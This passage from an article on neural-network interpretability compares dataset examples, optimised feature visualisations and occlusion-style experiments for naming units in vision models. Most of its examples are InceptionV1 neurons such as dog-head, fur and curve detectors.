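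*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes its prior from the unit's dataset examples. It optimises an image so that its activations in several layers match the distribution of those from the 50 image patches that most excite the unit, rather than maximising the unit's activation. To do this, it sorts both sets of values and reduces the differences between values of equal rank. This discourages the repetition of one pattern, common in older visualisations, unless real images repeat it too.

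VITAL acknowledges that matching would also copy the background. If a unit detects beaks and most birds in the dataset stand on grass, the picture would show grass. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance, calculated by tracing the unit's activation back through the network to whatever contributed to it. It relies mainly on this calculation, and much less on the optimisation, to separate causes from correlates.

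A test on output units, which stand for whole categories, shows how much the reference images matter. After Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other categories to the reference set, CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised the intended category in 47% of the visualisations, down from 67%. The network under study still assigned 99.9% of the visualisations to the intended category. A strong response from the network therefore doesn't guarantee that a picture is free of material from the prior.

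Their results for 90 hidden units also suggest checking whether a visualisation excites its unit at all. They compared each unit's response to the generated images with its response to the 50 real images that excite it most. A score of 0.5 means that a generated image excites the unit more than a real one half the time. VITAL scored 0.56, the older wave-based method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The older methods' images usually excited these units less than the best photographs did, so they are weak evidence that what they show is sufficient to excite the unit. Participants in a 58-person user study also found VITAL's images closer to a unit's top photographs than MACO's were, which is partly to be expected because VITAL builds its images from such photographs.

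Other methods use a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step. *Diffexplainer* (2024) feeds such a model a "soft prompt", a set of numbers in place of words, and adjusts the numbers until the pictures excite the chosen unit. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) makes the prompt readable. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, the diffusion model illustrates the sentence, and the unit's response guides changes to the words. This produces realistic pictures and a description in words without any dataset.

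The diffusion model, however, fills in whatever usually goes with the words. If the best available word for a snout detector is "dog", the picture will probably show a whole dog. Participants in a 100-person user study preferred DEXTER for matching meaning and context, but preferred *Diffexplainer*'s images for shape, texture and colour, which are part of the difference between a head and its fur. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that a prompt can't express many of the fine-grained or non-verbal features inside a network.

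Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompts. At each denoising step, it nudges the picture to raise the activation. They tried it on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Four people scored how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared theme, on a scale from 1 to 4, with activations roughly equal across methods. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for *Diffexplainer*.

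These scores measure whether a theme is clear, but a clear theme can be wrong, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT showed. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, study the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. They optimise in the model's compressed space, starting from a picture the model generates while they amplify the chosen feature. When they started from random noise, they got only noise for every feature they tested.

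The clearest success is feature 9984. Its dataset examples share no object or texture, but the optimised images consistently show strokes running from top left to bottom right. With this pattern in mind, one can see the same diagonal in the composition of the dataset examples. The strongest optimised image reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation.

Starting from a picture weakens the causal argument, because anything already in the picture can remain without raising the activation. This doesn't seem to have happened for feature 9984, since the amplified pictures showed no consistent diagonal. But while choosing settings, Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a house-like shape in one channel's starting picture, then found the same shape for unrelated channels that shared its random seed. Generating pictures for several unrelated units from the same seed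 is an easy way to detect details left over from the starting picture.

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Vis-Lens, which makes preferred images without optimising each one. It trains a model to arrange CLIP image embeddings so that those of images with high activations gather around one point and those of images with low activations gather around another. To make a preferred image, Vis-Lens moves a photograph's embedding towards the first point and passes the result to a diffusion model. Moving the embedding towards the second point gives an image that should suppress the target.

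Zhao and colleagues apply this to artificial units and to regions of the human brain. The images lowered predicted activity more than a competing method's images in all seven brain regions, but raised it more in only three. The speed and realism come with a drawback, because the model learns from which images go with high activations. If heads and snouts nearly always occur together in its training images, moving towards the high-activation point will tend to add both.

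### Why one image may show only one facet

Even with a perfect prior, the optimisation stops at the nearest local maximum, so it may produce only a cat face for a unit that responds to both cat faces and cars. Dataset examples have an advantage here because they can show many kinds of picture and many levels of activation.

*Feature Visualization* offers a simple remedy, which is to optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image m, one first computes a Gram matrix G_m, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j in a layer is active at the same positions:

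G_m[i, j] = Σ_p a_{p,i}(x_m) · a_{p,j}(x_m)

The diversity term compares these matrices for every pair of images. With each matrix written out as one long vector, vec(G_m), it is the negative sum of their cosine similarities:

C = −Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} [vec(G_m) · vec(G_n)] / (‖vec(G_m)‖ ‖vec(G_n)‖)

The optimisation then maximises C together with the activations of all the images. For two identical images, each similarity is 1 and C is −2, because the sum counts the pair in both orders. If no pair of channels is active together in both images, C is 0. Maximising C pushes the images towards different combinations of channels, while the activation objective keeps them activating the unit strongly. For some units, adding this term has changed what researchers thought the unit detected.

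Olah's group found that rewarding differences between images can introduce unrelated artefacts, such as eyes. Eyes that appear in only one of four diverse images are therefore weak evidence that the unit detects dog heads. The Gram matrix sums over positions, so it largely ignores where things are. Two images with the same parts in different places may count as nearly identical, so the diversity term does little to produce the scrambled heads that would test whether arrangement matters.

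The differences can also be unnatural. If a unit responds to many kinds of ball, the diversity term doesn't reliably put footballs in one image and golf balls in another. Grouping the dataset examples first can separate them better. Görgün and colleagues grouped the examples for a ResNet50 channel that responds to burritos and to dogs' bodies, and obtained a separate picture of each.

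## How have the two kinds of picture been combined in real cases?

A unit's top dataset examples include whatever usually accompanies the thing it detects, while a single feature visualisation, an image optimised to excite the unit, may show only one of several things that excite it. Olah and colleagues therefore use the two for different purposes in *Zoom In*. The visualisation establishes a causal link, because the optimisation added everything in it to raise the activation. The dataset examples test how the unit behaves in practice and whether a second kind of picture also excites it. They consider the two together "already quite a strong argument" about what a unit detects.

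*Curve Detectors* distinguishes several claims implied by calling a unit a "detector". Causality means that the unit detects the named feature rather than something correlated with it. Purity means that the unit has no meaningful second function. Generality means that it responds to a wide variety of instances, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. A "dog-head detector" could meet the first two criteria and still not respond to any poodle. A visualisation mainly supports causality, and dataset examples from the whole range of activation mainly support purity. Neither provides much evidence of generality, so the study relies on drawn curves for that.

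The cases below all come from InceptionV1. Olah's group chose most of them as illustrations, so they show how the reasoning works but not how often the two kinds of picture agree.

### A dog head or a snout: mixed4b:409

The photographs that most excite mixed4b:409 fit the first guess, a dog head, and equally well Olah's two rivals, a snout and head-only fur.

The feature visualisation fits the first guess best. Olah describes the image as a combination of snout, eyes and fur in a global structure. The eyes are evidence against a pure snout detector. If the unit detected only fur, the image that activated it most would be covered in fur, since a snout takes up space that more fur could fill.

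The arrangement of the parts matters as well as which parts appear. A unit that only added up eyes, snouts and fur would respond just as strongly if they were scattered over the image. Scattered images far outnumber orderly ones, so an orderly result is some evidence that the unit's response depends on the arrangement.

Olah ranks the hypotheses only qualitatively, saying that the unit detects something more like a dog head. His slides don't give the activation for a snout alone or for a head without one, so a reader can't tell how much of the response comes from the eyes. He then says that researchers who want to study a neuron more carefully can learn from neuroscience, and shows how a curve detector's response changes with orientation, but he reports no such measurements for mixed4b:409.

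His group often uses visualisations as "variable names" for neurons, because a picture is more memorable and informative than an index. Using a picture also avoids the choice between "head" and "snout with eyes", until someone describes the picture in words or uses it to predict the neuron's response to a new photograph.

The two pictures don't show whether a head with a hidden snout still excites the unit, whether the head of a fox or a toy dog would also excite it, or how far the parts can move before the response drops. The direction the head faces may matter too, since Olah and colleagues include mixed4b:409 in a circuit that handles left-facing and right-facing heads.

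Later work gives the arrangement hypothesis some indirect support. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied a variant of the sparse autoencoder to these layers and found that the features progressed from animal parts in specific positions in mixed4b to more general animal parts in mixed4e. If position matters to many features in mixed4b, it is more plausible that it matters to unit 409. But each feature is a combination of many units, so the result doesn't show whether position matters to this one.

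### The top of a head or fur: mixed4a:143

The first guess about what mixed4a:143 detects came from a visualisation rather than photographs. A simple optimisation produced an image with two eyes and edges that curve only downwards, which suggests the top of a dog's head. The rival hypothesis is that the unit detects fur, and that the eyes and the curve of the skull are incidental.

*Feature Visualization* tested this by adding the diversity term. Some of the resulting images had no eyes, and one had edges that curve upwards. The unit therefore seemed to need neither the eyes nor the downward curve, which left fur texture. The article then checked this conclusion against the dataset examples, including the photograph of the fur-coloured spoon, and found it broadly correct.

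The photographs were a real test of the fur hypothesis, because the hypothesis came first and they could have contradicted it. If every strongly activating photograph had shown the top of a dog's head, the eyeless images would have looked like oddities of the optimisation. The spoon is more informative than another twenty photographs of dogs, because it has no eyes, skull or snout, so none of these can be necessary for the unit to respond.

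The images without eyes show that eyes aren't necessary, but eyes may still increase the unit's activation. An optimisation with a diversity term trades some activation for greater variety. Suppose the unit's activation is 10 with eyes and 7 without them. If leaving out the eyes improves the diversity score by more than the equivalent of 3, one of the images will probably lack eyes, even though eyes account for 30% of the strongest response. Testing whether eyes have an effect would require comparing the images' activations, and the article shows only the pictures.

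The spoon also complicates the new label, because it matches fur in both texture and colour and so doesn't show which of them matters. Photographs of white fur and of a smooth brown wall would help to separate the two. Since the spoon has no fur, the unit may also be responding to any surface with the right fine pattern. In that case it detects the pattern, which is only correlated with fur. Each test replaced the label with a less specific one, and further tests might replace "fur texture" too.

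### Four units with two names each

*Feature Visualization* also sets dataset examples beside optimised images for four units and captions each pair with a question that offers two names for the unit. The first name fits the dataset examples and the second fits the optimised image. For each unit, it is easy to think of pictures that fit one name but not the other.

| Unit | Name from the photographs | Name from the visualisation | Pictures that could decide |
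|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4a:6 | baseball | stripes | a striped shirt; a plain white ball |
| mixed4a:240 | animal faces | snouts | a face with the snout covered; a snout alone |
| mixed4a:453 | clouds | fluffiness | a fleece blanket; a thin, streaky cloud |
| mixed4a:492 | buildings | sky | a wall that fills the frame; an empty sky |

In all four cases, we can conclude only that the photographs may have suggested the wrong name. The captions end in question marks, and the article doesn't report the activations for pictures like those in the last column. Anyone who doubts a caption can look further in Microscope, which OpenAI built partly so that other people could evaluate claims about particular units.

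The top photographs for units mixed4a:240 and mixed4b:409 both show animal heads, so each unit could be detecting either the whole head or just the snout. The visualisation favoured the head for mixed4b:409 and the snout for mixed4a:240. Because visualisation doesn't always favour the head, its result for mixed4b:409 is more credible.

In both the cloud and baseball cases, the question is whether the neuron detects an object or the object's texture or pattern. The cases differ in how often that texture or pattern appears on other things. Nearly all clouds in photographs are fluffy to some degree, so someone who used the wrong label would rarely notice a mistake until they saw a photograph of a sheep or a pillow. Stripes, however, are common on things unrelated to baseball. If mixed4a:6 detects stripes of the right width, the photographs that activate it moderately should include fences, shirts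 and zebras, and looking further down the ranking would quickly reveal the error.

The label for unit mixed4a:492 may confuse an object with its background. People who look at a photograph of a tower against the sky tend to name the tower, because it is the subject of the picture. But the unit does not distinguish subject from background, and the sky may well fill more of the crop than the tower. If the unit detects sky, then the label "building" names only what appears in front of the sky.

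A third possibility, which neither half of the caption covers, is that the unit responds to the line where a roof meets the sky. An empty sky and a wall that fills the frame would then both produce a weak response. This is plausible, given the unit in mixed4b that responds to trees in front of sky and ground.

*Feature Visualization* uses mixed4a:492 to illustrate a fuller display. It shows an image optimised to raise the activation, another optimised to lower it, and, between them, dataset examples with the maximum, slightly positive, slightly negative and minimum activations. This kind of display helps with a context case because the three hypotheses predict different photographs in the middle. If the unit detects sky, seascapes and aeroplanes should be near the top, and close-up photographs of buildings should be near zero or below. If it detects buildings, the order should be roughly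 reversed. If it detects rooflines, both groups should fall well below the towers.

All four units and the fur unit are in mixed4a. *Feature Visualization* labels this layer as one of patterns, with parts of objects in mixed4b and mixed4c and whole objects in mixed4d and mixed4e. So there was reason to doubt "baseball" and "building" before anyone optimised an image. Photographs show whole objects whatever the layer, because objects are what people photograph. Names based on photographs are therefore likely to overstate what units in earlier layers detect, as with the mixed3b unit that correlated best with "cat" but seemed to detect whiskers. In later layers, photographs may be a better guide. Since mixed4b:409 is only one block after mixed4a, the evidence from these units is a reason for caution about it, but not a strong one.

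### Clocks or curves: drawing the cause for each photograph

In the cases so far, someone looked at the photographs and the optimised image side by side. *Curve Detectors* combined them more closely for mixed3b:379, the unit whose top images are often clocks. The optimised image shows a curve, which suggests that the unit responds to the clock's rim. But a clock also has hands, numerals and a centre, and the unit's activation is a single number that doesn't show which parts contributed.

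*Curve Detectors* therefore made a separate visualisation for each photograph, in four steps.

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the activations in mixed3a, the layer just before the unit's own.
2. Multiply each activation by the weight that connects it to mixed3b:379. Before the network replaces negative values with zero, the unit's value is just the sum of these products and a constant, so each product is exactly what one earlier unit contributed at one position.
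3. Take the absolute value of each product, so that features that lowered the activation show up along with those that raised it.
4. Optimise an image that excites the mixed3a units in these proportions.

The result is a drawing of what influenced the unit in that photograph. The study concludes from these drawings that the photographs excite the unit because of the curves in them, not because they show clocks, as the photographs alone had suggested.

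The drawings also revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not counted as curves, so some photographs that had seemed to count against the unit no longer did. He had found such curves hard to judge because he had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of images of curves. The study suggests that the unit detects curves better than a person does in these cases.

That suggestion needs some care, because if the method finds a faint curve wherever the unit is active, no photograph could count as a counterexample to the curve hypothesis. The drawings also depend on the earlier units. If the units in mixed3a mostly detect lines and small curves, a drawing made from them will consist of lines and small curves whatever the photograph shows. It would be useful to compare these drawings with ones made from the same photographs for a different unit in mixed3b.

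Applying the same steps to a unit such as mixed4b:409 would produce a picture of the mixed4a features that excited it in one photograph of a dog. This picture could show whether the eyes contributed to the unit's response to that photograph, which neither the top photographs nor the ordinary visualisation can show.

### A dog head with impossible geometry

*Zoom In* presents another unit as a pose-invariant dog-head detector, one that responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The essay identifies the unit by its pictures and gives no index. Olah and colleagues say the geometry in its visualisation is not possible but the image is very informative, and that the dataset examples validate it. The strongest rival explanation is that the unit responds to eyes, fur and a snout wherever they are.

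The first guess could still be right despite the impossible geometry. Suppose the unit adds the evidence for a left-facing head to the evidence for a right-facing one. A photograph of a single dog supplies only one of the two, so the activation is 1. An optimised image can supply both if two snouts share an eye or grow out of the same patch of fur, which brings the activation close to 2. The strongest stimulus for such a unit should therefore look like this, even though no real dog does.

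A jumble detector should also produce an impossible image, since it doesn't require the parts to be in any particular arrangement. The dataset examples don't settle the question either. They show dogs in various poses, which supports invariance to pose, but every dog has its eyes above its snout, so the photographs are equally consistent with a head detector and a jumble detector.

Olah's group writes that the network could easily have made invariant neurons by looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and was somewhat surprised to find that it hadn't. But their evidence came from the weights, in which separate pathways handle left-facing and right-facing heads. They also suggest generating dog heads from a 3D model at different angles. The two pictures alone support the conclusion that the unit responds to the parts of a dog's head and tolerates changes of pose, but they don't establish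 whether it requires the parts to be arranged as a head.

The variety of poses doesn't by itself make this unit a mixture. *Zoom In* uses "multifaceted" for any feature that responds to several different cases, related or not.

### Several kinds of ball, or cats and cars

Two units from later layers show the difference between a broad concept and a mixture. For both, simple optimisation showed only part of what the unit responds to, and adding the diversity term showed more.

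For mixed5a:9, the diverse images showed several types of ball, which *Feature Visualization* describes as a mostly coherent idea despite their varied appearances. The first guess is therefore that the unit detects balls in general, but it might instead respond separately to each of a few familiar kinds. Dataset examples can't distinguish between these explanations if they contain only the familiar kinds. A better test is to use a ball that probably wasn't in the training data, such as one painted with a chessboard pattern. The unit should respond strongly if it detects balls in general, and weakly if it detects only the familiar kinds, unless the new ball resembles one of them.

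The label could also be too narrow. Balls are round, and most have a regular surface pattern, so oranges, globes and round lampshades might excite the unit too. The published pictures show that many balls excite mixed5a:9, but they don't rule out other round things.

For mixed4e:55, the diverse images showed cats and foxes, but also cars. Someone could still argue that the unit detects a single feature they have in common. A car seen from the front and a cat's face both have two bright discs side by side, with a darker shape between and below them. Perhaps the unit detects that arrangement and only seems to respond to a mixture of concepts.

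Olah and colleagues reject this kind of explanation. They report that the visualisations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, rather than some subtle shared feature. The causal argument supports them. Whiskers and fur would add nothing to the response of a unit that detected two bright discs, so the optimisation would have been unlikely to produce them. The legs are even clearer evidence that the unit responds to a true mixture of cats and cars, because a leg has no discs at all.

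The two descriptions of this unit don't quite match, however. *Feature Visualization* (2017) listed two types of animal face and the bodies of cars, while *Zoom In* (2020) listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The difference could come from the wording or from which images people looked at. Either way, a list of facets includes only what someone has found so far, and the pictures don't show whether it is complete. They also don't show how strongly the unit responds to each facet, which determines whether a car is likely to appear among its top twenty photographs.

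Neurons that seem to detect something else may also respond to cars. *Zoom In* reports that the layer after the car detector, mixed4c:447, has no equally pure car detector. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem to detect mainly dogs. Olah's group calls this superposition and thinks it saves neurons. As long as dogs and cars seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish the two.

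Superposition makes it harder to find a second kind of stimulus. If a dog unit carries only part of the car feature, a car may excite it only moderately, and the photographs that excite it most will all show dogs. A simple optimisation will probably produce a dog too. Cars would appear in the middle of the ranking of photographs, or in an optimisation that starts from a photograph of a car. *Feature Visualization* describes earlier work by Nguyen, Yosinski and collaborators that started optimisation from varied dataset examples, with limited success.

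### Sorting the photographs before naming them

When the examples are varied, it helps to sort them before deciding whether they have anything in common. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) automates this. It groups a neuron's top images by how similar the network's activations are, discards outliers, and computes a direction for each group. The number of groups suggests whether the neuron responds to one concept or a mixture.

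Neuron 16 in the study produced one cluster. Neuron 35, which activates highly for apples and for sports, produced separate clusters, and the images furthest along each new direction showed the two concepts separately. One would hope for a similar result with mixed4e:55, with separate directions for "cat" and "car".

But the number of clusters isn't a reliable count of concepts. Another neuron in the study yielded two clusters, one of general underwater scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. If the neuron responds to blue-green light or to underwater scenes in general, the method has split one broad concept in two. It could also split a fur detector's photographs into two clusters if they showed both dogs and rugs.

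The opposite mistake is also possible. Three of the top images of neuron 35 were dominated by a net-like pattern. Sports photographs often contain nets, so some of the neuron's apparent response to sport might be a response to nets. Clustering groups photographs by overall similarity, which a net behind a player barely affects. A natural next step would be to optimise an image for each cluster, which could show whether the sports cluster produces players, balls or mesh.

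More recent work often names features instead of individual neurons. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some previously uninterpretable neurons contribute to interpretable features. The analysis also found features, including additional curve detectors, that can't be seen by looking at one neuron at a time. *Uncovering Branch specialization* describes superposition as seemingly prevalent from mixed4a to mixed4e, which covers nearly all the neurons discussed here. "Dog head" could still be the right name for mixed4b:409, but the neuron is more likely to have a weak second function than the published pictures suggest.

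Mixtures also make later interventional tests difficult, because a polysemantic neuron confounds the causal pathways of all the concepts it encodes (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). If someone switches off mixed4e:55 and the network becomes worse at recognising cats, part of the change may come from the loss of evidence about cars. Looking for mixtures before running such tests is therefore worthwhile.

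### What to conclude when the pictures agree or disagree

When the two kinds of picture agree on a name for a unit, they usually support it against different alternatives, so counting them as two votes for that name can mislead. Suppose a unit's photographs and visualisation both show dog heads with eyes. Suppose also that eyes would appear in the visualisation with probability 0.9 if the unit detects heads, and 0.2 if it detects only snouts, because optimisation sometimes adds stray eyes. If the two hypotheses started at even odds, the visualisation makes heads 4.5 times as likely as snouts, a probability of about 82%. The photographs hardly change these odds, because both hypotheses predict photographs of complete heads.

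Twenty photographs that all show dogs are decent evidence against a common second stimulus but poor evidence against a rare one. Suppose that a tenth of all the photographs that strongly excite the unit show something other than dogs. Twenty drawn at random from that group would all show dogs only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the share were one in fifty, all twenty would show dogs about 67% of the time. Taking only the very top photographs is worse than a random draw if the second stimulus excites the unit less than dogs do. Olah and colleagues examined the curve detectors with seven kinds of argument and still don't fully exclude a rare secondary case.

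Agreement between the photograph and the visualisation also does not rule out a rival hypothesis that predicts both. The jumble detector hypothesis survived for this reason. Before accepting a name for a neuron, it helps to ask which rivals predict a different photograph or visualisation, and to treat the others as still open.

If the visualisation is narrower than the photographs, as when it shows a snout and they show whole animal faces, the narrower name is more likely to be right. Photographs are expected to contain extra things, whereas the optimisation could have added them but didn't. However, the optimisation may have stopped at one facet, or a smoothness penalty may have suppressed a part that contributes only a little. Generating several diverse visualisations can help with the first problem, and weakening the penalty can help with the second. If the rest of the face still doesn't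 appear, the next step is to find photographs, like the one of the fur-coloured spoon, in which the narrow feature occurs without the things that usually appear with it.

If the photographs are more varied than the visualisation, the visualisation is probably incomplete, and the unit's name shouldn't be based on it. One can sort the photographs into groups and make a visualisation for each. If all the groups share a visible property, such as roundness for balls, that property is the best candidate for the name, and new objects that have it should excite the unit. If the groups' visualisations have no more in common than any set of pictures would, the unit probably responds to several different things, each of which needs its own name and test.

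The visualisation can also contain details that the photographs mostly lack. The optimised images for curve detectors have bright, opposite colours on the two sides of the curve. According to *Curve Detectors*, this reflects a preference for a change of colour at the boundary, yet the units respond to curves more or less regardless of colour. An unexpected detail in an optimised image may therefore reflect only a mild preference. To learn how much it matters, one has to change that detail in an image and measure how the activation changes.

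## What happens when parts of an image are hidden, changed or moved?

To measure how much one element of a picture contributes to a unit's activation f, a researcher can change that element, keep the rest of the picture the same and compare the two activations. If x is a photograph of a dog's head and x′ is the same photograph without the snout, the snout contributes f(x) − f(x′) in that photograph. The eyes, the collar and the lawn appear in both versions, so none of them can explain the difference on its own. Removing only the snout is hard because something has to fill the gap.

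### Covering one region at a time

Covering part of an image with a plain patch, the simplest filler, is called occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph to find out whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and mapping the changes in activation as a heat map.

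For each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct category and the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, this channel responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the channel's activation and the probability of "pomeranian" fell, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

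In the other two examples, the two maps disagreed. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to the text on it, but the classifier depended most on a wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the classifier depended on a dog. Because a classifier combines many channels, a heat map of its output can't replace one made by recording a single unit, such as mixed4b:409.

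The size of the square also affects the result. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels wide, on the output for "tiger cat", and recommends 35 pixels as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. That is sensible for making a readable picture, but testing whether a neuron detects the head or just the snout requires a mask that fits the snout. On a snout 60 pixels across, a 10-pixel square hides about 3% of the area, so even a neuron that detects only snouts might barely react. A 90-pixel square would probably hide the eyes too.

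Zeiler and Fergus also took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the left eye, the right eye or the nose in each. For every pair of dogs, they measured how often the features in a layer changed in different directions. In layer 5, the average disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. Hiding an eye changed this layer fairly consistently from dog to dog. Some of the consistency may come from position, since the eyes of dogs facing the camera tend to be in similar places. In layer 7, the figures for the eyes and nose were almost the same as for random parts, perhaps because the upper layers were distinguishing between breeds.

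Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, applied occlusion to single units on a large scale. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a patch of 11 by 11 random pixels in a different place each time. They recorded how much each patch changed the activation, centred the maps of these changes on the point of strongest activation, and averaged them. The average shows the region that affects the unit, which is often much smaller than the one the network's architecture allows.

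In the deepest layer measured, the architecture allows a unit to respond to a square 195 pixels wide. The measured regions averaged 72 pixels wide in a network trained on scenes and 70 in one trained on ImageNet, roughly an eighth of that area. The same kind of measurement can help test Olah's first alternative, that mixed4b:409 is a snout detector with a large receptive field. If patches changed the unit's activation only when they covered the snout, the rest of the head in each crop would be irrelevant to the unit. If patches over the eyes and ears also changed the activation, the unit would be detecting more than a snout.

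### Cutting an image down to what is needed

One can also remove as much of an image as possible while the network still classifies it correctly. Zhou and colleagues divided a correctly classified photograph into segments and repeatedly removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct category's score least, until the network gave the wrong answer. The last version it classified correctly is a minimal image. When they used object outlines annotated by people, the minimal images of bedrooms kept the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Minimal images of art galleries kept paintings in 81% of cases.

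These minimal images preserve the network's answer, so they describe the whole classifier. The same procedure works for a unit if one replaces the category score with the unit's activation, f(x), and stops when it falls below, say, half its original value. Zhou and colleagues cite Tanaka's 1993 work in neuroscience, which similarly simplified images to study cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that processes objects.

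A minimal image shows that what remains is enough to excite the unit, but something else might have been enough too. Suppose a unit responds fully to either a pair of eyes or a snout. If the procedure removes the eyes first, the activation doesn't change, but the procedure then can't remove the snout without lowering the activation. The minimal image shows a snout, and the researcher may conclude that the unit detects snouts. Repeating the procedure with a different order of removal would reveal the mistake.

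### A two-by-two test

Covering the snout shows what the unit loses without it, and showing the snout alone reveals what it can do without the rest of the head. Combining these with the whole head and an image that contains neither gives a two-by-two design. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for a full head, 3 for a snout alone, 4 for a head with the snout masked, and 0 for neither. The snout adds 6 when the rest of the head is visible and only 3 when it isn't. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

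10 − 3 − 4 + 0 = 3

If the snout and the rest of the head contributed independently, the full head would produce an activation of 7. The extra 3 comes from having both together. Other kinds of unit give different patterns, as these invented numbers show.

| Unit | Full head | Snout alone | Head with snout masked | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit above | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
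| Pure snout detector | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-fur detector | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Either part is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The last row shows why occlusion alone can mislead. Covering either the snout or everything else leaves the unit's activation unchanged, so each seems irrelevant. The unit stops responding only when both are missing.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that the unit detects a head. Suppose a unit adds 6 for a snout and 7 for the other parts of a head, wherever they appear in its receptive field. It then subtracts 3 and outputs zero if the result is negative. A full head gives 6 + 7 − 3 = 10, a snout alone gives 3, and a head without a snout gives 4. An image with neither gives −3, which becomes 0. These outputs match the first row, yet the unit ignores how the parts are arranged.

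If we record the value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, the interaction is 10 − 3 − 4 − 3 = 0, so the apparent interaction came from the cut-off. An interaction that remains in these earlier values still shows only that the unit's response depends on several parts being present together. Testing whether the parts have to form a head requires moving them.

### Moving the parts

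In a scrambled-parts test, the researcher keeps the eyes, ears, snout and fur but puts them in the wrong places. As long as the parts stay within the neuron's receptive field, scrambling should lower the activation of a neuron that detects heads, but not of one that detects the parts in any arrangement.

Scrambling also creates new edges where the pieces meet and moves some pieces to places where the unit may be less sensitive. To help separate these effects from the effect of arrangement, the scrambled head can be compared with a head cut into the same pieces and reassembled correctly with the seams still visible, and with an intact head shifted about as far as the pieces moved. If the activation is 10 for the original, 9 for each of these controls and 4 for the scrambled head, then the changed arrangement accounts for most of the drop. The pieces also have to be large enough to leave each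 part intact, since otherwise even a pure snout detector would respond less to the scrambled head.

Golarai, Ghahremani and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct representations of configural and part information across multiple face-selective regions*, showed people natural and schematic faces, some with their internal parts randomly rearranged. The rearrangement lowered responses in the amygdala and the superior temporal sulcus, two brain areas with regions that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. These responses therefore depend at least partly on how the parts of a face are arranged.

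Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, studied cells in macaques that respond selectively to faces. The cells also responded to pictures of everyday objects in which people see a face. This response didn't require the face-like arrangement and came mainly from the parts that people see as eyes, which look like ordinary object parts when shown alone. People relied mostly on the overall arrangement to see a face in the same images, so someone who looked only at which images excited the cells could easily assume that the cells used the arrangement too. The result concerns illusory faces, so it doesn't settle what the cells need from real ones.

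### Drawing curves to order

The most thorough published tests of this kind on InceptionV1 are of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata and his co-authors drew artificial curves so they could change one property at a time, and recorded each unit's activation for every combination of orientation and radius. The drawings raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above a unit's average on the dataset. They contained no clocks, so the curve alone was enough to excite the units.

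They also varied colour and compared outlines with filled shapes. The units responded to curves largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. Olah and colleagues report that the units also responded as expected across different backgrounds. These results support the claim of generality.

The strongest rival explanation was that the units respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. They do respond somewhat to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, which one can think of as curves with an infinite radius. Cammarata's team therefore tested the units with angles. A unit responded when one side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The team then rounded off the corner in steps, and the unit's strongest response rose with each step. This increase is good evidence that curvature itself matters,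 though the team acknowledges that they couldn't test every shape.

A second experiment used real photographs, which avoids the worry that simple drawings are too artificial. The researchers took dataset examples that excited one curve detector and rotated them. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. Each detector's response formed a bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation, and together the ten detectors covered most of the circle. The largest gaps were near the top, and other units that respond to curves in two orientations help fill them.

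Testing all orientations can reveal responses that the top images don't show. Curve detectors in two earlier layers, conv2d2 and mixed3a, respond most strongly near one orientation but also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Curve detectors in mixed3b don't have this weaker response. Cammarata's hand-labelled images provide a further check on mixed3b:379 at ordinary activation levels.

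Synthetic stimuli can also lead a researcher to misname a neuron if they are all of one kind. When tested with curves, mixed4a:406 looks like an upward-facing curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles. But dataset examples show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata's team prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

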